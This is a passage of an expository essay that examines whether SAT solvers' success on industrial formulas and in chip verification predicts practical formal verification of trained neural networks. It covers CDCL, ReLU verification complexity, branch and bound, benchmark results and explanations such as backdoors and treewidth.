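# Does the success of SAT solving and chip verification predict that trained neural networks can be verified?

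## SAT solving, chip verification and neural network verification in brief

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Chip makers use formal verification routinely, and much of that work relies on SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that makes the formula true. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, yet solvers settle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

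Researchers have also built verifiers for trained neural networks. Verifying a network is also hard in the worst case, but some researchers expect practical tools to arrive anyway, as they did for SAT. Others doubt this because engineers design chips from modules whose purpose they know, while nobody designs the inside of a trained network. The disagreement depends on how the two kinds of tool work and on what "hard in the worst case" means.

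### The SAT problem

A Boolean variable is either true or false, also written 1 or 0. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a group of literals joined by "or". A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and looks for an assignment of values to the variables that makes every clause true. The clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (x or not y) are satisfiable because all three are true when x and y are both true. Adding (not x or not y) makes the list unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments makes exactly one clause false. Trying every assignment is practical for two variables but not for 300, which have 2^300 possible assignments, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros.

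In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For SAT the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

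If they are right, then whatever polynomial time bound one picks, every solver will exceed it on some formulas. This worst-case result would not establish which formulas those are, how common they are, or whether a chip company will ever encounter one. A solver could still finish in seconds on every formula its users give it.

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no known kind of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates (here, a satisfying assignment). Verification mostly requires showing unsatisfiability, because proving correctness means showing that no bad input exists.

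### How a circuit becomes a formula

Take an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c. Three clauses describe it completely:

- (not c or a)
- (not c or b)
- (c or not a or not b)

The first two clauses rule out a true output with a false input. The third rules out a false output when both inputs are true. Of the eight combinations of a, b and c, four satisfy all three clauses, and those are the rows of the gate's truth table. A NOT gate needs only two clauses, (a or c) and (not a or not c).

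To translate a whole circuit into a formula, a tool gives each wire a variable and writes down the clauses for each gate. The formula's satisfying assignments are the possible states of the circuit, and the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates. The engineer then adds clauses that describe what must never happen. In equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits compute the same function, the circuits share their input variables, and the clauses (p or q) and (not p or not q) force their outputs p and q to differ. Any satisfying assignment the solver finds gives an input on which the circuits disagree, and if the solver proves that there is none, the circuits agree on every input.

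### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s. It grew out of DPLL, an older and simpler search in which the solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. CDCL also records why the contradiction arose.

Suppose an instance contains these four clauses:

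1. (not a or b)
2. (not a or c)
3. (not b or not c or d)
4. (not d or not b)

It also has a variable e, which occurs only in unrelated clauses. The solver happens to decide e = true first, which changes nothing here. It then decides a = true. Clause 1 now has only one literal left that could make it true, so b must be true. Clause 2 forces c = true in the same way. With b and c both true, clause 3 forces d = true. These forced steps are called unit propagation. Both literals in clause 4 are now false, which is a conflict.

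The solver traces the conflict back by resolution. If one clause contains d and another contains "not d", the clause made of all their remaining literals follows from the two. Clauses 4 and 3 give (not b or not c). Clause 2 was the reason for c, and resolving with it gives (not a or not b). Clause 1 was the reason for b, and resolving with it leaves (not a). As *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) explains, the solver can get these steps from its record of assignments and reasons. It stops once the clause contains only one literal from the latest decision or its consequences, which here happens only at the last step.

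The learned clause is "not a", and e does not occur in it. The solver adds the clause, goes back to the point before any decision, and permanently sets a = false. If a conflict elsewhere in the instance later makes it switch e to false, it will not try a = true again. DPLL does not learn clauses, so it would reach the same conflict again under e = false. If it had guessed k unrelated variables before a, it could reach that conflict up to 2^k times.

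Learned clauses usually contain more than one literal. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, work through a formula of eight clauses. The solver decides x1 = 1, then x3 = 0, then x7 = 1, reaches a conflict, and learns the clause (x3 or not x8). The clause does not contain x1 because the first decision did not contribute to the conflict. The solver then returns to the second decision, where x3 = 0 now forces x8 = 0.

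Extra learned clauses can also slow a solver down. The same researchers recorded every clause that Glucose 4.1, a leading solver, learned on an instance, added random subsets of those clauses to the original formula, and ran the solver again. On surprisingly many instances, the average running time became much longer. Solvers periodically delete learned clauses, partly because a very large collection slows propagation, but the experiment suggests there are other reasons to delete them.

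### What it means to verify a neural network

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a fixed function to each resulting number. In the networks that people most often verify, this function is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

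Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that writing down when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network to recognize dogs. Verification therefore deals with narrower properties that people can write down. The most familiar is local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's decision. Networks that control something allow other properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved, among other things, that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

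A neural network verification problem consists of a network N, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, both made of linear equations and inequalities. The task is to determine whether some input x meets the input condition while N(x) meets the output condition. Users normally set the output condition to the negation of the property they want, so any such x is a counterexample. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses SAT solving's terms, calling a query SAT if such an x exists and UNSAT if the property holds on the whole input set.

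Two tiny networks in Bollig's notes show why a few test runs cannot replace verification. Both have two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a line of algebra shows that it outputs the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig observes that it is less clear what it computes. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which suggests that it computes the maximum to within about 0.2. But on (10, 0) it gives 10.853, an error about four times as large. To determine whether the error stays below 0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 10, a verifier would have to find a counterexample like this one.

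### Phases, bounds and splitting

A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its input is at least 0, and outputs that input. It is inactive when its input is negative, and outputs 0. If every neuron stays in one known phase, the network is a linear function, and the verification question becomes a linear program (a system of linear inequalities), which computers can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from neurons whose phase depends on the network's input.

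A small example network from Isac and colleagues has three inputs, i1, i2 and i3, each between 0 and 1. One neuron receives 2·i2 + i3, which lies between 0 and 3. It is always active, so it is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function. Another receives i1 − i2, which lies between −1 and 1. It is unstable because it can be active or inactive depending on the inputs, and a verifier may have to try both phases. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n combinations of phases, each of which gives a linear program. Katz and colleagues report that solvers given a naive encoding of the problem show this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory, and that the approach is workable only for very small networks. Their collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each.

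Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by computing bounds. A one-input example is enough to show how. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the task be to prove that y is never more than 1.2. (The function is simply the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1, but a verifier has only the weights to go on.)

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the range of values each neuron can output from the ranges of its inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample either, because no x gives y = 2. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, so it adds the first neuron's output at x = 1 to the second's output at x = −1.

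Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x is at least 0, the first neuron is active and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, which completes the proof, but the split replaces one problem with two subproblems.

A third method needs no split. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces each unstable ReLU by a triangle that contains its graph. If the neuron's input c lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output d satisfies

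d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

All three inequalities are linear, hence the name linear relaxation. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (−x + 1)/2 for the second, and these sum to 1 for every x. So y is at most 1 and the property holds, even though both neurons are still unstable. The triangle proves the property and the interval does not because the triangle's upper line depends on x, so the two x terms cancel when the lines are added.

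Relaxation alone is not always enough. On the same range, z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5, so z ≤ 0.6 holds. But the triangles allow the first neuron to output 0.75 at x = 0.5 while the second outputs 0, so the best bound they give is 0.75, and the verifier has to split into two cases. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive and z = 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and outputs exactly x, and the relaxation of the second now gives z ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof.

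This mixture of the two methods is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole input set and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem into cases, usually by fixing the phase of one unstable neuron, computes a new bound for each case, discards the cases that the bound settles, and splits the rest further. The number of cases it visits depends on how tight the bounds are and which neurons it chooses to split on, and ranges from a handful in favourable problems to exponentially many in the worst case.

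A verifier that finishes the splitting is complete, meaning that it always returns a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier only computes a relaxation. It runs in polynomial time, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, but it may return "unknown" for properties that are true. On the query about z, a verifier that used only the triangles would return "unknown".

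### Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input which meets a given condition and produces an output which meets another is NP-complete. The idea behind the hardness half is that ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates. On inputs that are 0 or 1,

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1).

For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, since two ones give ReLU(1) = 1, a single one gives ReLU(0) = 0, and two zeros give ReLU(−1) = 0. Negation is 1 − x, which needs no ReLU. AND and NOT are enough to build any formula, so every SAT instance has a network, not much larger than the formula, that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The network can output 1 only if the formula is satisfiable, and always can if it is, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would be a fast solver for all of SAT. The published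 proof uses an OR gadget instead of AND, computing 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) for a clause with three literals p, q and r, and adds up the outputs of all the clauses. Negating the inputs and output of the AND gadget gives the same OR gadget for two literals.

The construction so far fails because a network also accepts fractions. No assignment satisfies all four of the earlier clauses on x and y. But at x = y = 1/2, each literal has the value 1/2, each pair of literals adds up to 1, and each of the four OR gadgets outputs 1, so the network wrongly indicates that all the clauses hold. The construction therefore needs an extra part that keeps the inputs at 0 or 1, or close enough. The part that Katz and colleagues first added does not do this. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out the error and proposed ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x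 − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired their own version in a different way, and the theorem itself was never seriously in doubt.

The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. The original proof used the input as the certificate but didn't show that some suitable input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of phases, which records whether each neuron is active or inactive. Once the phases are fixed, a single linear program settles the rest. Verification therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and purely linear parts the network has. The difficulty lies in choosing the phases, and branch and bound searches through those choices.

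Restricting the network's shape does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the extended version of their paper, that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, and also when every weight and constant is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide if they can be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, to networks of width four with a single input x between 0 and 1. For these networks, deciding whether some x gives the output 0 is NP-complete, and deciding whether the output is at least 1/2 for every x is coNP-complete. A complete verifier certifies the second kind of statement when it reports that a property holds.

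All of these proofs use networks constructed to encode a formula, and none concerns trained networks. Cook and Levin's theorem likewise does not concern formulas derived from chip designs. SAT and neural network verification are equally hard in worst-case theory, which gives no reason to expect either to be easier in practice.

When people call SAT tractable, they mean that solvers finish within acceptable time and memory on the instances somebody needs solved, not that SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. The usual evidence is performance on collections of benchmarks. Network verifiers also compete on benchmarks, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Tractability in this sense is always relative to a set of instances. For networks, an instance includes the property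 and the input set as well as the weights, and the input set can greatly affect how hard the instance is. If x in the first example ranges from 0.2 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, both neurons are stable, and interval arithmetic alone proves that y is at most 1.

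## The inference from SAT to trained networks, premise by premise

Researchers who expect network verification to become practical because SAT solving did seldom write the argument out. In full it runs:

1. SAT is NP-complete.
2. Solvers settle industrial SAT instances all the same.
3. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete.
4. Whatever made SAT practical on industrial instances also holds for trained networks.
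5. So the verification of trained networks will become practical.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) appeal openly to this history in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, which introduces a verifier called VeriStable. They concede that the number of phase combinations is daunting for realistic networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons, but reply that sophisticated algorithms solve very large SAT instances despite a similar worst case. In the abstract, they also give a version of premise 4, that the clauses that arise in network verification share "important characteristics with industrial SAT benchmarks".

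### Premises 1 to 3 leave the question open

Premise 1 is a theorem, and so is premise 3 for ReLU networks. But many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifying these networks is at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks, and the problem's exact complexity is an open research question. If the problem lies outside NP, the parallel with SAT is weaker for these networks.

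Premise 2 describes a strong observed pattern, but it has exceptions. *SAT Solvers* (Lipton, 2009) recounts a workshop where Ed Clarke and others maintained that solvers easily handle every instance that arises naturally. Paul Beame, who helped Lipton with the post, was skeptical. Verification researchers had previously been working on PSPACE-hard problems, which most theorists believe are harder than NP-complete ones, so NP-complete problems came as a relief. Solvers also sometimes failed, and nobody understood why. They have improved a great deal since 2009, but premise 2 is still not guaranteed to hold.

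Even if all three premises are true, they imply nothing about trained networks, as an example from Lipton's reply to a reader shows. Suppose somebody keeps handing you graphs and asking you to colour the points with four colours so that no two linked points match. The problem is NP-hard in general, but you succeed every time because every graph so far has been planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and planar graphs always have such a colouring. Nobody in your world has thought of planarity, so you don't know why you succeed.

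If a new supplier starts sending graphs, you can infer little about them from your past success, because it depended on a property that you never noticed and cannot check for. Premise 4 corresponds to the assumption that the new supplier's graphs are also planar.

### Premise 4 depends on why SAT became practical

"Whatever made SAT practical" is a placeholder, and premise 4 means something different for each explanation that might fill it. Lipton lists four candidates.

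| Why industrial instances might be easy | What premise 4 would then require |
|---|---|
| They behave like random formulas of a kind that solvers handle well | Queries about trained networks behave like such formulas too |
| The graph of links between their variables has low treewidth (it is close to a tree, so a solver can work piece by piece) | The links between neurons form such a graph |
| They inherit a modular structure from the circuit | Training produces modules that a verifier can exploit |
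| Designers revise a circuit until the solver can check it | Developers revise or retrain a network until a verifier can check it |

If low treewidth explains the success, premise 4 looks false for fully connected networks, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. If designers' revisions explain it, the premise depends on what developers are willing to change, and gives no reason to expect success with an already trained network that somebody wants to keep as it is. People usually have modularity in mind as the explanation, but Lipton himself points out that solvers do not break the AES cipher, whose circuit is highly structured.

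Duong and colleagues' experiments record how many problems each verifier solves and how long it takes, not the characteristics that they believe the two kinds of clause share. The comparison is also less direct than it sounds, because the clauses in a chip instance describe the gates, while VeriStable's initial clauses hold for any network. VeriStable gives each neuron one Boolean variable for its phase, and these clauses require only that the neuron be active or inactive. The weights enter through linear constraints, which a separate procedure handles. The verifier learns the informative clauses from conflicts, so their structure depends on the search as well as on the network. The resemblance may be real, but this paper's evidence for premise 4 is that techniques borrowed from SAT worked.

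### NP-hardness alone does not rule out practical verification

The weakest conclusion that SAT's history supports is that a proof of NP-hardness does not by itself make practical verification impossible. Premises 1 and 2 are enough for this, since a single NP-complete problem that people routinely solve refutes the rule that NP-hard problems can't be solved in practice.

Some arguments do rely on that rule. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to secure AI by specifying correct behaviour face fundamental and not merely practical limits. Part of the case is a proof, from ongoing work, that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are "computationally intractable (NP-complete)". This is fair in the theorist's sense of "intractable", assuming that P differs from NP. But SAT is intractable in the same sense,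 and chip makers use SAT solvers every day. To show that NP-completeness would limit engineers, Young would need to establish that the instances they care about are among the hard ones. The history of SAT has no bearing on Young's separate arguments from information theory and physical engineering.

### Solver techniques will bring large gains

A stronger conclusion is that methods from SAT solving will make network verifiers much better than they are now. This requires only the part of premise 4 that says the search through neuron phases has some of the regularities that SAT techniques exploit, such as conflicts that recur for the same reason. It does not require verifiers to scale as SAT solvers do.

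There is good evidence that techniques from SAT solvers help verify neural networks. VeriStable combines parallel search and restarts, both adapted from SAT solvers, with a method for detecting stable neurons during the search. It solved 48 of 51 deliberately difficult problems, while its predecessor NeuralSAT solved 4. NeuralSAT's developers then adopted the same three additions and reported a significant improvement in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks NeuralSAT fourth of thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound specialised for networks. So a design modelled on SAT solvers is competitive, though it does not dominate the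 field.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If AI systems can write verifiers this good, solver techniques may improve quickly for reasons unrelated to premise 4.

The 51 problems concern networks with at most about 5,000 neurons. If a verifier's work doubles with each additional unstable neuron, making the verifier a thousand times faster lets it handle only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Speed-ups of this kind would not extend verification from thousands of neurons to millions. That would require the exponential growth to stop, as seems to have happened on industrial SAT instances.

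### Verifiers will handle deployed networks and properties that matter

The strongest conclusion, and the one that interests people concerned with AI safety, is that verifiers will handle networks as large as those companies now deploy and will prove properties that matter to the people affected. This conclusion requires premise 4 in full and several other assumptions.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that current tools come nowhere near verifying trained networks. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing library, and describes himself as a friend of formal verification who objects to over-claiming. He considers model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far larger than anything the tools can usefully verify.

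Later reports support his account of the state of the art. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that scaling beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and a model with three billion has more than twenty times as many. Parameter counts are a crude guide to difficulty, since a large network may have few unstable neurons on a small input set. But the competition has no benchmark that combines a very large network with a far-reaching property. One set of benchmarks covers safety certificates for control systems, which must hold over the entire bounded state space, but its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Another covers chatbots that must disclose that they are not human, or must not give harmful medical advice, but the network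 being verified is a sentence classifier with 128 hidden neurons. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector for the classifier, and the proof does not cover that model.

None of this counts against premise 4 as a forecast, because a critic in the early 1990s could have said much the same about SAT solvers and large chips.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that many verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. He considers conclusions that ignore the difference "completely irrelevant". That is too strong where a proof leaves a margin. If a verifier shows that a score stays 0.2 above its threshold, and someone also proves that rounding errors never add up to 0.2, the property holds for the network as it runs. Close to the threshold he is right, so the competition organisers now run every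 proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the software. They concede that borderline cases may still change with the details of execution. This problem doesn't arise when a SAT solver checks a gate-level formula, because the formula's variables and the circuit's signals are both Boolean.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbol systems, while people want guarantees about the physical world. This objection would hold even if verifiers ran instantly. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance would not fail through bugs of its own, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so even a perfect software proof would not address the other 80%. One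 critic replied beneath the post that Dickson had overstated the proposals he was attacking. The critic noted that their proponents had suggested, for instance, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much narrower than proving an arbitrary sequence harmless to the human body. This is a fair point, but it does not support the inference from SAT, because a proof about a synthesiser's control system is not a proof about a trained network.

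Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose proposals for provably safe systems are Dickson's main target, expect AI to overcome many of the present obstacles to proving systems safe. Dickson grants that AI will help with theorem proving but doubts that it will soon help with modelling the world or writing specifications, which he considers harder. An AI prover could also be useful without analysing a network's weights. It could verify ordinary software, or a small checker that blocks a network's actions unless they come with a valid proof of safety. Success with either would make AI systems safer but would not test premise 4.

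The problem of specification also affects how large a system solvers can verify. Engineers verify large systems by splitting them into components, proving that each one meets its own specification, and combining the results. They can't do this for a network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in logic. One alternative is to specify the whole vehicle's behaviour, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, and to derive what the vision network must guarantee from that requirement. Dickson cites *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and colleagues, which discusses the layers of uncertainty between such a vehicle's model and the actual road. Researchers who take this approach design systems to be verifiable, rather than expecting finished networks to be easy to verify.

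### Which precedent counts, and what would refute premise 4

The argument generalizes from one success, and much depends on what that success is an example of. If it is an example of an NP-complete problem that industry badly wanted solved, then verifying trained networks belongs to the same class, but so do problems on which solvers have made little progress. There is also a selection effect, since people cite SAT as a precedent because it worked out. If the relevant class is systems whose designers understood them and could revise them, trained networks fall outside it. Ladner and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast the successful verification of "traditionally designed systems" with neural network verification, which they call an open problem.

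The record of neural network verification is a better guide than the analogy to either SAT solving or chip verification. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 had about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition has about ten thousand times as many. That growth is impressive, but a benchmark can be included in the competition without any tool solving it, and the properties to be checked for the largest networks are narrow.

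One could test premise 4 by training networks of increasing size in the ordinary way, keeping the type of property fixed, and measuring how much more computation a complete verifier needs as the networks grow. Steep exponential growth that persisted through several generations of verifiers would count against the premise. One could also compare each trained network with a copy whose weights have been shuffled within each layer. If the two were equally hard to verify, training would have contributed nothing that the verifier could use. Unless researchers agree on a test like this in advance, defenders of the premise can blame every failure on immature tools.

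Not every hard network is relevant. One competition benchmark consists of random SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, and difficulty there would reveal nothing about training. Another comes from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A simple rewriting of this kind starts from a neuron ReLU(c) with c between 1 and 3, which is always active. The expression

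ReLU(ReLU(c − 2) − ReLU(2 − c) + 2)

equals ReLU(c) for every c, but its two inner neurons are both unstable. At c = 2 the triangle relaxation allows an output of 2.5, where the true value is 2. How hard a network is to verify thus depends on how its weights represent the function as well as on the function itself, and an explanation of easy instances has to account for that.

One comparison in the 2026 competition report comes close to the test. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make robustness easier to prove, in three pairs of a standard and a wider network, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The share of timeouts rose from 6.58% for the standard network to 14.33% for the wider one in one pair, rose from 2.36% to 4.01% in another, and stayed at about 1.3% in the third. Overall, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000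 tasks. Two sizes and one verifier are too few to establish a growth rate, and the results are weak evidence about ordinary networks, which aren't trained to make proofs easier.

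## What makes industrial SAT instances easy

Under Premise 4, trained networks share whatever made SAT practical, so we need to know what that was. Better programs and faster computers are only part of the explanation, because the same solvers on the same computers still fail on random formulas much smaller than the industrial formulas they solve. Industrial formulas must have some property that makes them easier, and researchers have spent more than two decades trying to identify it.

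### Better algorithms and faster computers

GRASP, an early CDCL solver, appeared in 1996. Chaff followed in 2001 and made the method fast enough for large industrial formulas. Many of the formulas that made these solvers famous had tens of thousands of variables and came from bounded model checking, which determines whether a circuit can reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reported that solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses.

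Computers also became much faster over those years. To separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better solvers, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. They tested 200 formulas from earlier solver competitions, with a limit of 900 seconds per formula. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

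| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved about 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers solved about 94 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues see no clear winner between algorithms and hardware, but give algorithms a slight edge. That edge disappears if a formula counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, because new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new computer then tie at 124.

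New solvers on the new computer averaged 191, a gain of 138 over the old combination. Changing only the solvers or only the computer gave gains of 27 and 41, in one order or the other. Better solvers and better hardware therefore each increased the benefit of the other, and it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the gain to either. Some new solvers also seem to depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 computer but the worst of the three new ones on the 1999 computer, and the researchers suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines.

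The new computer did not help the simplest method, DPLL, an older search without clause learning. Donald Knuth's implementation of it solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. DPLL did solve 45 on the new computer once a preprocessor had simplified the formulas, so preprocessing matters as well as clause learning.

### CDCL runs are resolution proofs

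Resolution, the rule that CDCL uses to derive learned clauses, is also a proof system. A resolution refutation is a list of clauses in which each clause either belongs to the formula or follows from two earlier clauses by resolution. The list ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. For example, (x or y) and (not x or y) give y, while (x or not y) and (not x or not y) give "not y". Resolving y with "not y" gives the empty clause, so three steps prove that the four clauses are unsatisfiable.

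Whenever a CDCL solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses and the steps that produced them form a resolution refutation. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) uses this to show that the solver's running time is at least the length of the shortest refutation, up to a polynomial factor. Better rules for choosing variables or restarting the search don't change this bound, and neither does preprocessing that only removes clauses or adds clauses that follow by resolution.

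So the unsatisfiable industrial formulas that CDCL solves quickly must have short refutations. But for a certain range of ratios of clauses to variables, almost all large unsatisfiable random formulas have only exponentially long refutations. We therefore can't explain why industrial formulas are easy by saying that SAT is hard in the worst case but easy on average.

A short refutation helps only if the solver finds it. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) review results showing that CDCL with restarts can match any resolution refutation to within a polynomial factor if it always chooses the right variable, but that finding a short refutation is NP-hard even when one exists. A full explanation of SAT's success therefore has to show both that industrial formulas have short refutations and that solvers' rules of thumb lead to them.

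Most proposed explanations use a measure, a number computed from a formula and supposed to be favourable for industrial formulas. Li and colleagues divide these measures into correlative and rigorous ones. A correlative measure differs between industrial and random formulas and tends to vary with solving time. A rigorous measure comes with a theorem that limits how hard any formula with a favourable value can be to solve.

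An explanation of why industrial SAT instances are easy needs both a correlation and a theorem. A correlation alone may break down on a new kind of formula. A theorem doesn't explain anything if industrial formulas don't meet its conditions, or if it applies to an algorithm that solvers don't use.

### Strong backdoors

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed backdoors in 2003. A strong backdoor is a set of variables such that, however one fixes them, a fast method can solve what remains. If the set contains k variables, there are 2^k ways to fix them, so the total cost is at most

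2^k × (a polynomial in the size of the formula).

The exponential part of the running time depends only on k, the number of variables in the backdoor. With a strong backdoor of 20 variables, a solver would have to solve about a million easy problems, even if the formula had ten million variables.

In any formula that describes a circuit, the circuit's inputs form a strong backdoor, because once they have values, unit propagation computes every other wire. But this backdoor is often too large to help. Two circuits that each multiply the same pair of 32-bit numbers share 64 inputs, and checking all 2^64 settings at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. The bound can explain fast solving only if there is a much smaller backdoor and the solver finds it, or at least behaves as if it had, since the bound doesn't include the time spent searching for the right variables.

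The evidence that industrial formulas have such small sets is weak. Mull and colleagues mention that some structured formulas seem to have small backdoors and that researchers have observed correlations between backdoor size and solver performance. However, estimating the size of a backdoor takes so much computation that it's unclear whether those formulas are representative of large industrial ones. Li and colleagues report that industrial formulas can have large or small backdoors, and that backdoor size doesn't correlate strongly with solving time. Both groups cite a 2005 study by Kilby and colleagues, and their summaries are compatible if the correlation exists but is weak. Strong backdoors are a rigorous measure, but there is little evidence that their size correlates with solving time.

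### Treewidth

Treewidth is defined for graphs, so the formula must first be represented as a graph, usually with a point for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same clause. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree. A chain or any other tree has treewidth 1, while a graph in which all n points are linked to each other has treewidth n − 1.

A chain of variables shows why low treewidth helps. Suppose every clause links two consecutive variables in the sequence x1 to x1000. An algorithm can move along the chain and record, for each value of the current variable, whether some choice of the earlier variables satisfies all the clauses so far. Each step checks four combinations of neighbouring values, so the whole chain takes about 4,000 checks instead of 2^1000. In graphs with higher treewidth, the algorithm has to keep a table for several variables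 at once. Its running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula, provided the division into pieces is supplied.

This guarantee applies to an algorithm that fills in tables, and CDCL solvers don't work that way. Industrial formulas also often lack the small treewidth it requires. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Mateescu that found easy industrial formulas with large treewidth, and later work that found treewidth alone doesn't seem to correlate with solving time.

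### Community structure

The most popular measure since about 2012 has been modularity, which network researchers originally developed for graphs such as social networks. It is high if one can divide the variables into communities with many edges inside them and few between them. For a given division, modularity is

Q = the sum, over all communities C, of e(C)/m − (d(C)/2m)².

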